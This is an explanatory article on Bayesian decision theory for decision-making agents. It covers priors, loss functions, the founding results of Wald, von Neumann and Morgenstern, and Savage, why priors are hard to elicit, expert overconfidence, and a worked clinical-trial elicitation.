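# Choosing a Prior and a Loss Function for a Decision-Making Agent

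## What does a decision-making agent need to be told before it can choose?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The agent can be a physician deciding whether to treat a patient, an inspector deciding whether to accept a shipment, or a computer program acting on someone's behalf. In the standard version of the theory, which statisticians call Bayesian, somebody has to supply two inputs. One is a *prior*, the probability distribution the agent holds over the unknown quantities before it sees the data. The other is a *loss function*, which gives a number for how bad each action is in each possible state of the world. Given both inputs and a model of how the data arise, the agent can calculate the best action. The theory does not provide either input, and getting them is much of the difficulty of using it.

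### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem starts with a set of *states*, the ways the world could be. The agent does not know which state is the true one. The problem also includes the *actions* open to the agent and, usually, some *data* that bear on the state. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) gives the example of an inspector judging a batch of manufactured goods. The state is the proportion of defective units, the actions are to accept or reject the batch, and the data come from a random sample, because inspecting every unit would cost too much.

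Write θ for the state, a for the action and x for the data. The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability of the data under each possible state. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior p(θ):

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the sum of p(x | θ) p(θ) over all the states, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The distribution on the left is the *posterior*, the agent's probabilities after taking the data into account.

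The loss function L(θ, a) gives the loss from action a when the state is θ. Economists more often work with *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is; a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss, with each state weighted by its posterior probability:

E[L(θ, a) | x] = Σ L(θ, a) p(θ | x), summed over θ

The *Bayes act* is the action with the lowest posterior expected loss, which is calculated with sums for discrete quantities and integrals for continuous ones. An agent that plans ahead needs a rule covering every data set it could see. The University of Bath lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* prove that the best overall rule is to wait for the data and then take the Bayes act.

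### A medical test

A test for a disease has 90% sensitivity, meaning that 90% of people with the disease test positive, and 90% specificity, meaning that 90% of people without it test negative. Two physicians look at a patient's positive result. Before the test, one put the chance that this patient had the disease at 1%, and the other at 5%.

Imagine a thousand patients for whom the first physician's prior is right. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 who do not have it, 99 test positive as well. So 9 of the 108 positives have the disease, and the posterior is 8.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

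0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

For the second physician the count is 45 out of 140, or 32.1%.

Neither figure settles whether to treat. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that treating a healthy patient costs 1 unit, and that leaving a sick patient untreated costs k units. Then k is the *cost ratio*, the loss from wrongly not acting divided by the loss from wrongly acting. If q is the posterior probability of disease, treatment has an expected loss of 1 − q and no treatment has an expected loss of kq. Treatment is the Bayes act when 1 − q is less than kq, which rearranges to

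q > 1 / (1 + k)

| Cost ratio | Treat if the posterior exceeds | Prior 1%, posterior 8.3% | Prior 5%, posterior 32.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 9 | 10% | Do not treat | Treat |
| 19 | 5% | Treat | Treat |

Two physicians who agree about the test and the losses, but have different priors, can make opposite decisions about the same patient. Suppose failing to treat a sick patient is 9 times as bad as treating a healthy one. The first physician does not treat, because treatment has an expected loss of 0.92 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.75. The second treats, because the corresponding losses are 0.68 and 2.89. At a ratio of 19 both treat, and at a ratio of 1 neither does, so at those ratios their different priors don't change the decision.

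A much smaller difference in priors than that between 1% and 5% can change the decision. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), so the physician should treat when the prior odds times 9 times the loss ratio exceeds 1. With a loss ratio of 9, the threshold is a prior of 1 in 82, or about 1.2%, just above the first physician's 1%.

The same numbers show whether the test was worth doing. At a loss ratio of 9, the physician with the 1% prior would withhold treatment whatever the result, so the test is useless for this decision. The physician with the 5% prior would treat only after a positive result, so for that physician the test is useful. Pauker and Kassirer, who introduced threshold reasoning into medicine in the 1970s, worked out the general case in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), with one threshold probability for testing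 and another for treating without testing.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the utility a sick patient gains from treatment, H is the utility a healthy patient loses from it, and B/H is the cost ratio. Correct decisions need not have zero loss in this form, because the threshold depends only on differences in utility. They also warn against counting an event twice, once in the probabilities and once in the utilities. When a patient has already had one blood clot, for example, a scan that reveals a new clot both makes the diagnosis and records the outcome that treatment should prevent. To avoid this, they take the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the risk of the outcome instead.

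### What the loss function has to contain

The unit and zero point of the losses above were arbitrary, but they do not affect the agent's choice. Multiplying every loss by a positive number c and adding a constant b changes each action's expected loss from E[L] to cE[L] + b, so the action with the lowest expected loss stays the same.

Goldstein, in *Statistical Decision Theory*, works through a decision about whether to insure against theft. The chance of theft is 1 in 20. The owner's utilities are 100 for being uninsured with no theft, 96 for insured with no theft, 80 for insured with a theft, and 0 for uninsured with a theft. Insuring has an expected utility of 95.2 and not insuring has 95, so the owner should narrowly prefer to insure. Subtracting each utility from 100 turns it into a loss, and the expected losses are 4.8 for insuring and 5 for not insuring. Multiplying the losses by ten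 makes these 48 and 50, so the owner should still insure. Changing the probability can change the decision. If the chance of theft falls to 1 in 25, the expected losses on the original scale become 4.64 for insuring and 4 for not insuring, and the owner should go without insurance.

To choose between gambles, the agent needs to know how large the gaps between outcomes are relative to one another, not just how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

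### What Wald, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage showed

Abraham Wald built the statistical side of the theory. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds its main concepts in a 1939 paper, though not always under their later names. Wald's 1950 book treated estimation, hypothesis testing and the design of experiments as cases of one decision problem. Wald took the loss function as given, a "datum of the problem", but conceded that it can be hard to set up in numbers, especially when the decision is whether to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. Berger (1985), in *Utility and Loss*, gives the example of an exclusive company that is considering selling its best-known product in discount stores. The company can estimate the extra profit fairly easily, but not the cost of the lost prestige.

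Wald had stronger doubts about priors. He thought that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. Nevertheless, in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not the Bayes solution for some prior, some Bayes procedure does at least as well whatever the true state. A statistician who wants to avoid needlessly bad procedures can therefore consider only Bayes procedures, whether or not they believe a prior exists.

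But requiring only that a rule be Bayes for some prior excludes little. A rule that estimates every patient's temperature as 37 degrees, ignoring the thermometer, is the Bayes procedure for someone who was certain beforehand that the temperature was 37. Wald's criterion cannot exclude this rule, because its error is zero when the true temperature is 37, and no rule that responds to noisy readings can match it there.

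Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with utility. They considered choices among lotteries whose probabilities the agent knows, and in an appendix to the second edition of their book on game theory they derived numerical utility from axioms about preference. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences do not run in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be outweighed.
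- If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and its choices determine its utility function except for the zero point and the unit. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

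Outside a casino, an agent is seldom given the probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived them from preferences as well. Savage's agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns a consequence to every state, as a bet assigns a payoff to every horse in a race. Someone who would rather have $100 if horse B wins than $100 if horse A wins must think B is more likely to win. This inference requires that the choice of horse not depend on the size of the prize, and that the ranking of prizes not depend on which horse wins. Savage made both conditions axioms, and Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, call them the pillars of the separation of belief from value. If an agent's preferences satisfy all seven of Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, for which the agent always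 prefers the act with the higher expected utility. (This uniqueness depends on treating a prize as equally valuable in every state; without that assumption, choices alone do not determine both the probabilities and the utilities.) In the preface to the second edition, Savage (1972) saw no need to revise this part radically, but would have added less formal arguments alongside the axioms.

"As if" means that the agent need not have any numbers in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probability and utility derived from an agent's preferences need not match its actual beliefs and desires.

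The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but they don't determine which probability and utility it should have. A physician could coherently hold either prior in the table above with any of the three cost ratios. Pawitan and Lee observe that Savage, in his account of learning from data, does not discuss how to get the prior. The theorem derives a probability and a utility from preferences, whereas real users start from a prior and a loss and compute the preferences. An agent that already had coherent preferences over every conceivable act would not need a prior or a loss function, because it could pick the act it liked best.

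A puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais illustrates how much the axioms leave open. Most people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. No utility function allows both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first requires 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $2,500,000, and the second requires the opposite. Savage made both of the popular choices, noticed the conflict, and reversed the second. The axioms required him to change one of the choices but didn't determine which, since, as Pawitan and Lee point out, reversing the first would have restored consistency just as well.

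### When each input matters most

The prior matters most when data are few. Suppose the patient takes a second test, whose errors are independent of the first's, and it is also positive. The odds multiply by 9 again, and the physicians' posteriors rise to 45% and 81%. At a cost ratio of 9, both physicians now treat. A third positive result raises the posteriors to 88% and 97%. But another test can also make the physicians disagree. At a cost ratio of 1, where the threshold for treating is 50%, they agree after one test, disagree after two, and agree again after three.

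Goldstein's production line example illustrates the effect of sample size. An inspector estimates the proportion of acceptable items, using a prior from the beta family (a standard set of distributions for proportions, with parameters α and β) and a loss that penalises errors more heavily when the proportion is low. After k acceptable items in a sample of n, the Bayes act is to estimate (α + k − 1) / (α + β + n − 1). Suppose one inspector's prior has a mean of 20% (α = 2, β = 8) and another's has a mean of 80% (α = 8, β = 2). If 7 items out of 10 are acceptable, they estimate 42% and 74%. If 700 out of 1,000 are, they estimate 69.5% and 70.1%. The estimates converge as the sample grows, but a state to which the prior gives probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior probability.

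The loss function matters whenever some errors are worse than others. If missing a disease were exactly as bad as treating a healthy person, the physician could just act on the more probable state. Otherwise, the threshold for treatment moves away from 50%. A patient with a 30% chance of disease is treated if missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, but not if the two errors are equally bad. Bayes' rule updates the prior but not the loss function. More data can make a wrong ratio harmless by pushing the posterior so near 0 or 1 that any reasonable threshold gives the same answer, but it can't help if the loss function ranks the actions wrongly even when the true state is known. For example, an agent whose loss function includes only the price of the drug will withhold treatment from a patient it knows to be ill.

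## Why is it hard to turn knowledge into a probability distribution?

The two physicians needed only one number each for their priors, because the patient either had the disease or did not. Most unknown quantities can take many values, and a prior has to give a probability to every range of them. People's knowledge is usually less specific. A shipping agent may know that a delivery will probably arrive within ten days or so of its due date without having a particular distribution in mind. To turn this knowledge into a prior, someone has to add assumptions, and the shipping agent has to make judgements that people often make badly.

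### A few judgements fit many distributions

Suppose the agent thinks the delivery is equally likely to be early or late, with a 25% chance of being more than ten days early and a 25% chance of being more than ten days late. These answers fix the median and the *quartiles*, the two values that enclose the middle half of the probability, but not the rest of the curve. A normal distribution (the bell curve) fits the answers, but a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump and much thicker tails, fits them too. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom also fits, and its tails are thicker than the normal's but thinner than the Cauchy's.

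| Distribution | More than 10 days late | More than 50 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25% | 0.04% |
| Student's t | 25% | 1.6% |
| Cauchy | 25% | 6.3% |

A buyer has to decide whether to arrange a backup supply in case the delivery is more than 50 days late. If having no backup when one is needed is 99 times as bad as arranging one needlessly, the buyer should arrange it when the probability of such a delay exceeds 1%. The agent's answers fit all three distributions equally well, but the normal distribution implies that the buyer should not arrange a backup, while the other two imply that the buyer should.

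Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, that the analyst, not the expert, normally chooses the family of distributions. *Practical challenges and methodological flexibility in prior elicitation* describes such added assumptions as an important source of flexibility because they determine the prior's shape. The analyst could ask more questions about the tails, but people answer those especially badly.

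### Several unknowns at once

Most models contain more than one unknown. Someone who learns that a drug works better than expected in men will usually raise their estimate for women too. How far they should raise it depends on the *joint distribution*, which assigns probabilities to combinations of values. Separate priors for the drug's effect in men and its effect in women are not enough to determine the joint distribution.

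A joint normal distribution has a covariance matrix, a square table with a variance for each quantity, which measures its spread, and a covariance for each pair, which measures how the two vary together. For d quantities, the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 different entries, which is 3 for two quantities, 55 for ten, and 5,050 for a hundred. With a hundred quantities, only 100 of the entries are variances. The other 4,950 are covariances, and experts find it hard to judge even one.

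The entries also have to be consistent. Suppose an expert puts the correlation between A and B at 0.9, between B and C at 0.9, and between A and C at 0.5. No distribution has all three correlations, even though each looks reasonable on its own. If A, B and C each had a variance of 1, the variance of A + C − 1.8B would be −0.24, and variances can't be negative. With the other two correlations at 0.9, the one between A and C has to be at least 0.62. In the comments on a blog post by Vehtari, a co-author of the review, a reader recalled the statistician Jay Kadane describing in about 1982 how hard it was to get people to give valid matrices, and concluded that statisticians should estimate covariances from data instead.

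Treating the unknowns as independent avoids all these questions, but independence can be a strong claim. Suppose a model has 100 coefficients, each for the effect of a different factor, and the analyst gives each one an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prior looks modest, with most of its probability between −2 and 2, but together they imply a 95% chance that the sum of the squared coefficients is between 74 and 130. An expert who thinks that only about five of the factors have any effect would expect a sum nearer 5. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) uses a similar example to argue that checking a prior one parameter at a time is not enough.

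### Can a prior be judged without the likelihood?

Some parameters, such as the weight of a star, describe things that exist whether or not anyone models them, but others have meaning only inside their model. A Bayesian neural network can have thousands of parameters, and no expert could say what value would be plausible for any one of them. The only way to judge a prior for such parameters is to work out what data it predicts, which requires the likelihood.

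Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt think the likelihood matters for meaningful parameters too. Their main example is a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior, which treats all differences as equally likely, leaves that estimate as it is. But the proportion of girls born is remarkably stable at about 48.5%, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. If the prior is instead normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the posterior mean is

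8 × s² / (s² + 3.3²)

| Prior for the difference | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 3.3 points | 99% |
| Normal, s = 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 64% |
| Normal, s = 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 0.1 points | 53% |

The survey is so imprecise relative to the plausible differences that the prior determines the answer. If the true difference were 5 points or more, 3,000 people would have been a large sample, and a flat prior would have worked well.

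The prior's influence can also depend on the data. If a treatment succeeds in 40 of 75 patients, the estimated failure rate is 47% under either a uniform prior or a beta prior with both parameters equal to 1/2. If it succeeds in all 75, the estimate is 1.3% under the uniform prior and 0.7% under the beta prior.

In some models the influence of the prior never disappears. Gelman and colleagues discuss the Gaussian process, a standard model for a quantity that varies along a line, such as the temperature along a road. One parameter sets how much the quantity varies, and another sets the distance over which nearby values stay similar. Taking more readings along the same stretch of road helps estimate only a combination of the two. Large variation over long distances fits the readings as well as small variation over short ones, so the choice between them depends on the prior, however many readings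 there are.

The opposing view is that a prior should come before any model of the data. In this position, which Gelman and colleagues call *maximalist*, the prior contains everything the agent knows about the quantity before the measurement, and the agent should be willing to bet on it. One argument for this view is that a physician's probability that a patient is ill should not change because the laboratory has switched to a different test. If it did, two tests on one patient would start from contradictory beliefs, and it would be unclear how to combine their results. Mikkola and colleagues report that statisticians have not settled which view is right.

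Gelman and colleagues reply that any prior a person can write down is approximate, and that the likelihood determines which of its errors matter. The survey of parents fits both positions. A maximalist would have rejected the flat prior before seeing any data because it misrepresented what people already knew about births, but how much harm it did depended on the survey. The maximalist position is much harder to apply to the parameters of a neural network, because nobody has beliefs about them.

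### Priors of zero and priors that are nearly flat

An analyst can accidentally build certainty into a prior. An expert who says that a rate is between 20% and 60% may mean only that values outside that range are unlikely, but a uniform prior over the range gives those values zero probability, which Bayes' rule can never raise. If the true rate is 80%, more data will concentrate the posterior just below 60%, and the agent will become increasingly certain of a wrong value.

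Evidence can raise a tiny prior probability, but not a prior of zero. Each positive result on the medical test described earlier multiplies the odds of disease by 9. A patient whose prior chance of disease was one in a million has an 83% chance after seven independent positive results. If the prior was zero, the probability stays zero after any number of positive results. The usual advice, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, is to assign zero only to what is logically impossible, such as a negative standard deviation.

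Worry about excluding the truth makes very wide priors attractive, and they seem to assume almost nothing. But a prior that is vague about a parameter can be extreme about what the parameter predicts. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, shows how. Suppose that half of all patients recover without a drug, and that the drug adds β to the log-odds of recovery (the logarithm of the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering). The recovery rate with the drug is then

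p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Values of β between −2.2 and 2.2 cover every recovery rate from 10% to 90%. A normal prior for β with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 puts only 17% of its probability in that range.

| Standard deviation of the prior for β | Probability that the recovery rate is between 10% and 90% | Probability that it is below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | Under 0.001% |
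| 2.5 | 62% | 7% |
| 10 | 17% | 65% |
| 100 | 2% | 96% |

So an analyst who chooses a standard deviation of 10 to be cautious is assuming the drug will probably either cure nearly everyone or stop nearly everyone from recovering. A small trial may not correct this. If ten patients take the drug and all ten recover, the posterior probability that the recovery rate is above 99% is about 82% with a standard deviation of 10, and about 20% with a standard deviation of 2.5.

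Some practitioners use priors far wider than these, but Mikkola and colleagues advise against it. Gelman and colleagues suggest testing any prior by asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" A prior that is flat for the recovery rate is uneven for β, so "flat" has no single meaning here, and there are several competing rules for choosing an uninformative prior.

### Errors in judging probabilities

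Experts also can't read off their own beliefs perfectly, which is a separate problem from the difficulties above. Mikkola and colleagues warn that even an expert with excellent knowledge of the subject and statistics may use mental shortcuts that bias the answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described several of these shortcuts in 1974.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. An analyst who mentions last year's figure before asking for this year's could bias an expert in the same way. *Availability* is the tendency to judge how common something is by how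 easily examples come to mind. A physician who has just missed a rare disease may overestimate its frequency for some time.

Overconfidence is the error that affects priors most directly, because it makes distributions too narrow. The classic study is Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969). Their subjects were mostly Harvard Business School students, all of whom knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, the students gave their quartiles and two more extreme values. Half the true values should have fallen between the quartiles, but only about a third did. One group gave extreme limits that should have excluded 2% of the true values but excluded 46%. Another group gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 47% of the true values fell outside them, so an analyst who took those limits literally would have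 given the truth a prior probability of zero almost half the time.

Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. They had further groups assess ten quantities, showed them their results, urged them to spread out their extreme values, and had them assess ten more. The groups' limits should have missed 2% of the true values. They missed 39% before the training and 23% after it, which is still more than ten times the intended share.

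Students answering questions outside their expertise may not be a fair test. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied senior finance executives, who estimate future returns as part of their job. In 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, the executives forecast the next year's return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low value that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The resulting 80% intervals contained the actual return in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts.

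That percentage is weaker evidence than you'd expect from the number of forecasts, because everyone answering in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the decade included a financial crisis. The widths of the intervals are better evidence. They averaged 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that historical range.

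Expertise may improve people's estimates without reducing their overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for interval estimates about both the industry and the university. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

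Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, looked for the cause by asking 594 people about quantities such as the commuting time of a random worker in a given American city. Participants set a bar for each range of values to show how likely they thought it was. On average, their confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than their accuracy, yet their distributions were only slightly narrower than the real spread of commutes, incomes and so on.

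The participants did not allow for their own ignorance. If commuting times in a city have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a person's guess at the average could easily be off by 10 minutes, the person's distribution should have a standard deviation of about 14. Participants who did not know the true median should therefore have given wider distributions than those who learned it before answering, but the two groups' distributions were about equally narrow.

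Telling people to widen their intervals is an unreliable remedy for overconfidence, because an expert who has heard of the problem may already have done so. Gelman (2025), in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, proposes giving a naive interval, with no adjustment for overconfidence, and then widening it by a fixed factor. If a typical person's 50% interval contains the truth 33% of the time, and the distribution is normal, the interval should be about 1.5 times as wide. Gelman tried this on American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage. His naive range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, and the correction, made on a logarithmic scale, widened it to between 13,000 and 150,000. The true figure was 89,214, which the naive range already contained. One case can't test the method, and a single correction factor doesn't account for the large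 differences between people and between questions that Alpert and Raiffa found.

It is also not entirely clear what people mean by an interval. Mandelkern and a co-author point out that people give intervals of very similar width whether they are asked for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence. Someone reading the answers off a distribution in their head would give a wider interval for higher confidence. People may instead be trying to give a useful answer, and a range wide enough to be almost certainly right is often too wide to be useful. In that case the studies are weaker evidence that people are irrational, but an analyst who turns the intervals into a prior will still get one that is too narrow.

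### Why few people use formal elicitation

Researchers have worked since the 1960s on *elicitation*, structured procedures for drawing out an expert's knowledge and expressing it as a prior. Mikkola and colleagues find that only a tiny fraction of people who build Bayesian models use the available tools. They give three kinds of reason for this and consider them about equally important, but say they lack direct evidence for some parts of their account.

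- **Technical:** Nobody has an accurate, efficient method that works for any model. Most research deals with a single parameter or a particular family of models, and methods for several parameters at once rarely work beyond textbook examples.
- **Practical:** The tools are separate from the software in which people build models. Someone working in Stan, a popular program for Bayesian modelling, cannot open an elicitation window for the model on the screen. Testing whether a tool helps is also expensive, since it takes skilled modellers and may take weeks or months.
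- **Societal:** Many scientists distrust subjective priors, and elicitation has no famous success to win them over. Funding and interest stay low as a result.

These reasons reinforce one another, because a convincing success would require good software, and good software is hard to fund without such a success. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that it would be enough to start with one prominent application, such as the models that estimated how government measures affected the spread of COVID-19.

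Without formal elicitation, analysts mostly set priors themselves. *Prior Setting in Practice* (Sarma and Kay, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom knew Bayesian statistics at least moderately well, and interviewed nine of them. All 50 set priors for the same experiment, which tested whether a person's posture affects how much risk they take in a game of inflating a virtual balloon. They set one prior for the typical number of pumps, which could not exceed 128, and one for the ratio between the two postures.

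In the interviews, people mostly combined three strategies. They centred the prior on a value they expected, matched its tails to an interval they thought reasonable, or judged by eye how much of the curve lay beyond some value. Several chose a Student's t distribution over a normal one because its thicker tails would do less damage if their assumptions were wrong.

Textbooks often recommend a "weakly informative" prior, which rules out absurd values but otherwise has little influence on the result. Sarma and Kay judged from the answers that 26 of the 50 tried to set one for the ratio between postures. The priors those 26 chose covered the whole range the software allowed, with standard deviations from 0.2 to 1 on the logarithmic scale. With a normal prior centred on no effect, a standard deviation of 0.2 means being 95% sure that posture changes the number of pumps by a factor of less than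 1.5. A standard deviation of 1 raises that limit to about 7. Past experience accounted for some of the difference. Researchers who knew psychology's record of failed replications tended to choose narrow priors, while others wanted priors even wider than the software offered.

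## How is a prior drawn out of an expert?

Eliciting a prior usually takes four stages. The analyst chooses the experts and the questions, the experts answer, and the analyst fits a distribution to the answers. The experts then review the fitted distribution and correct it, which can mean going back to an earlier stage. The organisers of one clinical trial in a rare childhood disease published a detailed account of all four stages.

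### One elicitation from start to finish

Polyarteritis nodosa is an inflammation of the arteries that affects about one child in a million and is nearly always fatal without treatment. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer, so doctors would prefer another drug, mycophenolate, unless its six-month remission rate was more than 10 percentage points lower. A conventional trial to test this would need 513 children on each drug and take well over 30 years. The organisers of the MYPAN trial expected to recruit only 40 children in four years, so the prior would strongly affect the conclusion. In *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) describe how they elicited this prior from 15 specialists at a two-day meeting.

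The organisers had decided beforehand to ask about two quantities. One was the remission rate on cyclophosphamide, p_C. The other compared it with p_M, the remission rate on mycophenolate, on the log-odds scale:

θ = ln[p_M / (1 − p_M)] − ln[p_C / (1 − p_C)]

The statisticians treated opinions about p_C and θ as independent and calculated the prior for p_M from them. For example, if p_C is 70% and θ is −0.23, p_M is 65%. The doctors therefore didn't have to judge how the two remission rates vary together. A doctor who learned that cyclophosphamide worked better than expected would probably raise their estimates of both rates, but might not change their view of how the drugs compare.

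The meeting began with training, in which a statistician explained Bayesian reasoning and then briefly showed the doctors a glass jar of 60 wooden blocks, some pink and some black. Each doctor estimated the most likely proportion of pink blocks and gave a second proportion that they were 75% sure the true one exceeded. Software turned the two answers into a prior. Four volunteers then drew five blocks each, and everyone watched the posterior change.

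The real questionnaire asked for four numbers. These are the answers of two doctors whose opinions were extreme for the group:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely remission rate on cyclophosphamide | 65% | 80% |
| Rate they were 75% sure it exceeded | 45% | 55% |
| Chance that mycophenolate is better | 63% | 10% |
| Chance that mycophenolate is inferior | 5% | 50% |

"Inferior" means worse by more than the 10-point margin, so the last two rows need not add up to 100%.

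Each doctor filled in the questionnaire alone, then went through it with a statistician, whose program drew the distributions the answers implied. The program also gave an *effective sample size*, the number of patients a trial would need to produce the same certainty. Doctors could change their answers until they agreed that the curves matched their opinion. A group discussion then revealed that some doctors had misread questions, and the group agreed on a joint prior the next morning.

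The group's most likely remission rate on cyclophosphamide was 70%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 91%. That opinion was equivalent to data from only 5 patients. Their opinion about θ was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug, even though they had already become less certain after seeing its effective sample size. The trial would put about 20 children on each drug, so the doctors' opinion about how the drugs compare would count for nearly twice as much as the data.

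The organisers also had unpublished results from a similar trial of 132 adults and 8 children with a related disease. They asked the doctors how relevant that trial was before showing them any results, so the doctors could not judge its relevance by whether they liked the outcome. After the update, the most likely remission rates were 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate.

The doctors' approval of the curves is evidence that the prior matched their opinions, but the meeting had no way to test whether those opinions were right.

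*Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases* describes a 2016 meeting that reused the MYPAN agenda for a childhood bone disease. Such meetings are expensive. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, the statistical companion to the MYPAN account, explains that meeting in person allows training and feedback, but telephone calls and postal questionnaires can reach a wider range of experts.

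### Ways of asking the questions

*The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a British government guide, covers four methods for asking one expert about one quantity, such as the proportion of patients who will respond to a new drug.

- **Bisection:** The expert names the median, the value that the response rate is equally likely to be above or below. They then split each half in the same way, which gives the quartiles.
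- **Tertiles:** The expert names two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts.
- **Probabilities:** The facilitator, who runs the session, names the values and the expert supplies the probabilities. For example, how likely is it that fewer than 20% of patients will respond?
- **Trial roulette:** The expert places chips in bins. With 20 chips, each stands for a probability of 5%. An expert might put 5 chips below 20%, 7 between 20% and 35%, 4 between 35% and 50%, and 4 above 50%.

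With chips, the expert can see the shape of the distribution and needs no technical vocabulary. But with 20 chips, the expert can't express a probability smaller than 5%, and the choice of bins can affect the answer. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, warn that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they are offered.

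Falconer and colleagues also describe questions that avoid probabilities altogether. The facilitator offers two bets on an event E. In the first, the expert wins A dollars if E happens and loses B dollars if it does not. The second is the other side of the same bet: the expert wins B dollars if E does not happen and loses A dollars if it does. If the expert's probability for E is p, the first bet has an expected value of Ap − B(1 − p), and the second has the same value with the sign reversed. An expert who chooses the first therefore has

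p ≥ B / (A + B)

With A = 3 and B = 1, choosing the first bet means p is at least 25%. Each choice gives only one inequality, so eliciting a whole distribution takes many bets and tires the expert. Falconer and colleagues suggest using bets to check answers the expert has already given in another way.

Experts need training whatever the format. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a set of documents and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed so that even an untrained facilitator could run a competent elicitation. SHELF workshops always include training because, as O'Hagan explains in *SHELF*, medians and quartiles are unfamiliar to most experts and take time to learn. O'Hagan also offers an online course so that experts can practise before the workshop.

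### Fitting a distribution to the answers

The simplest fit uses a mean and a standard deviation. A beta distribution with parameters α and β has mean m = α / (α + β) and variance m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1). If the expert's mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then

α + β = 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.10² − 1 = 21.75

Splitting this total according to the mean of 0.35 gives α = 0.35 × 21.75 = 7.61 and β = 0.65 × 21.75 = 14.14. The fitted prior puts 95% of its probability between 17% and 56%. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) uses this example to introduce a package for the statistical language R.

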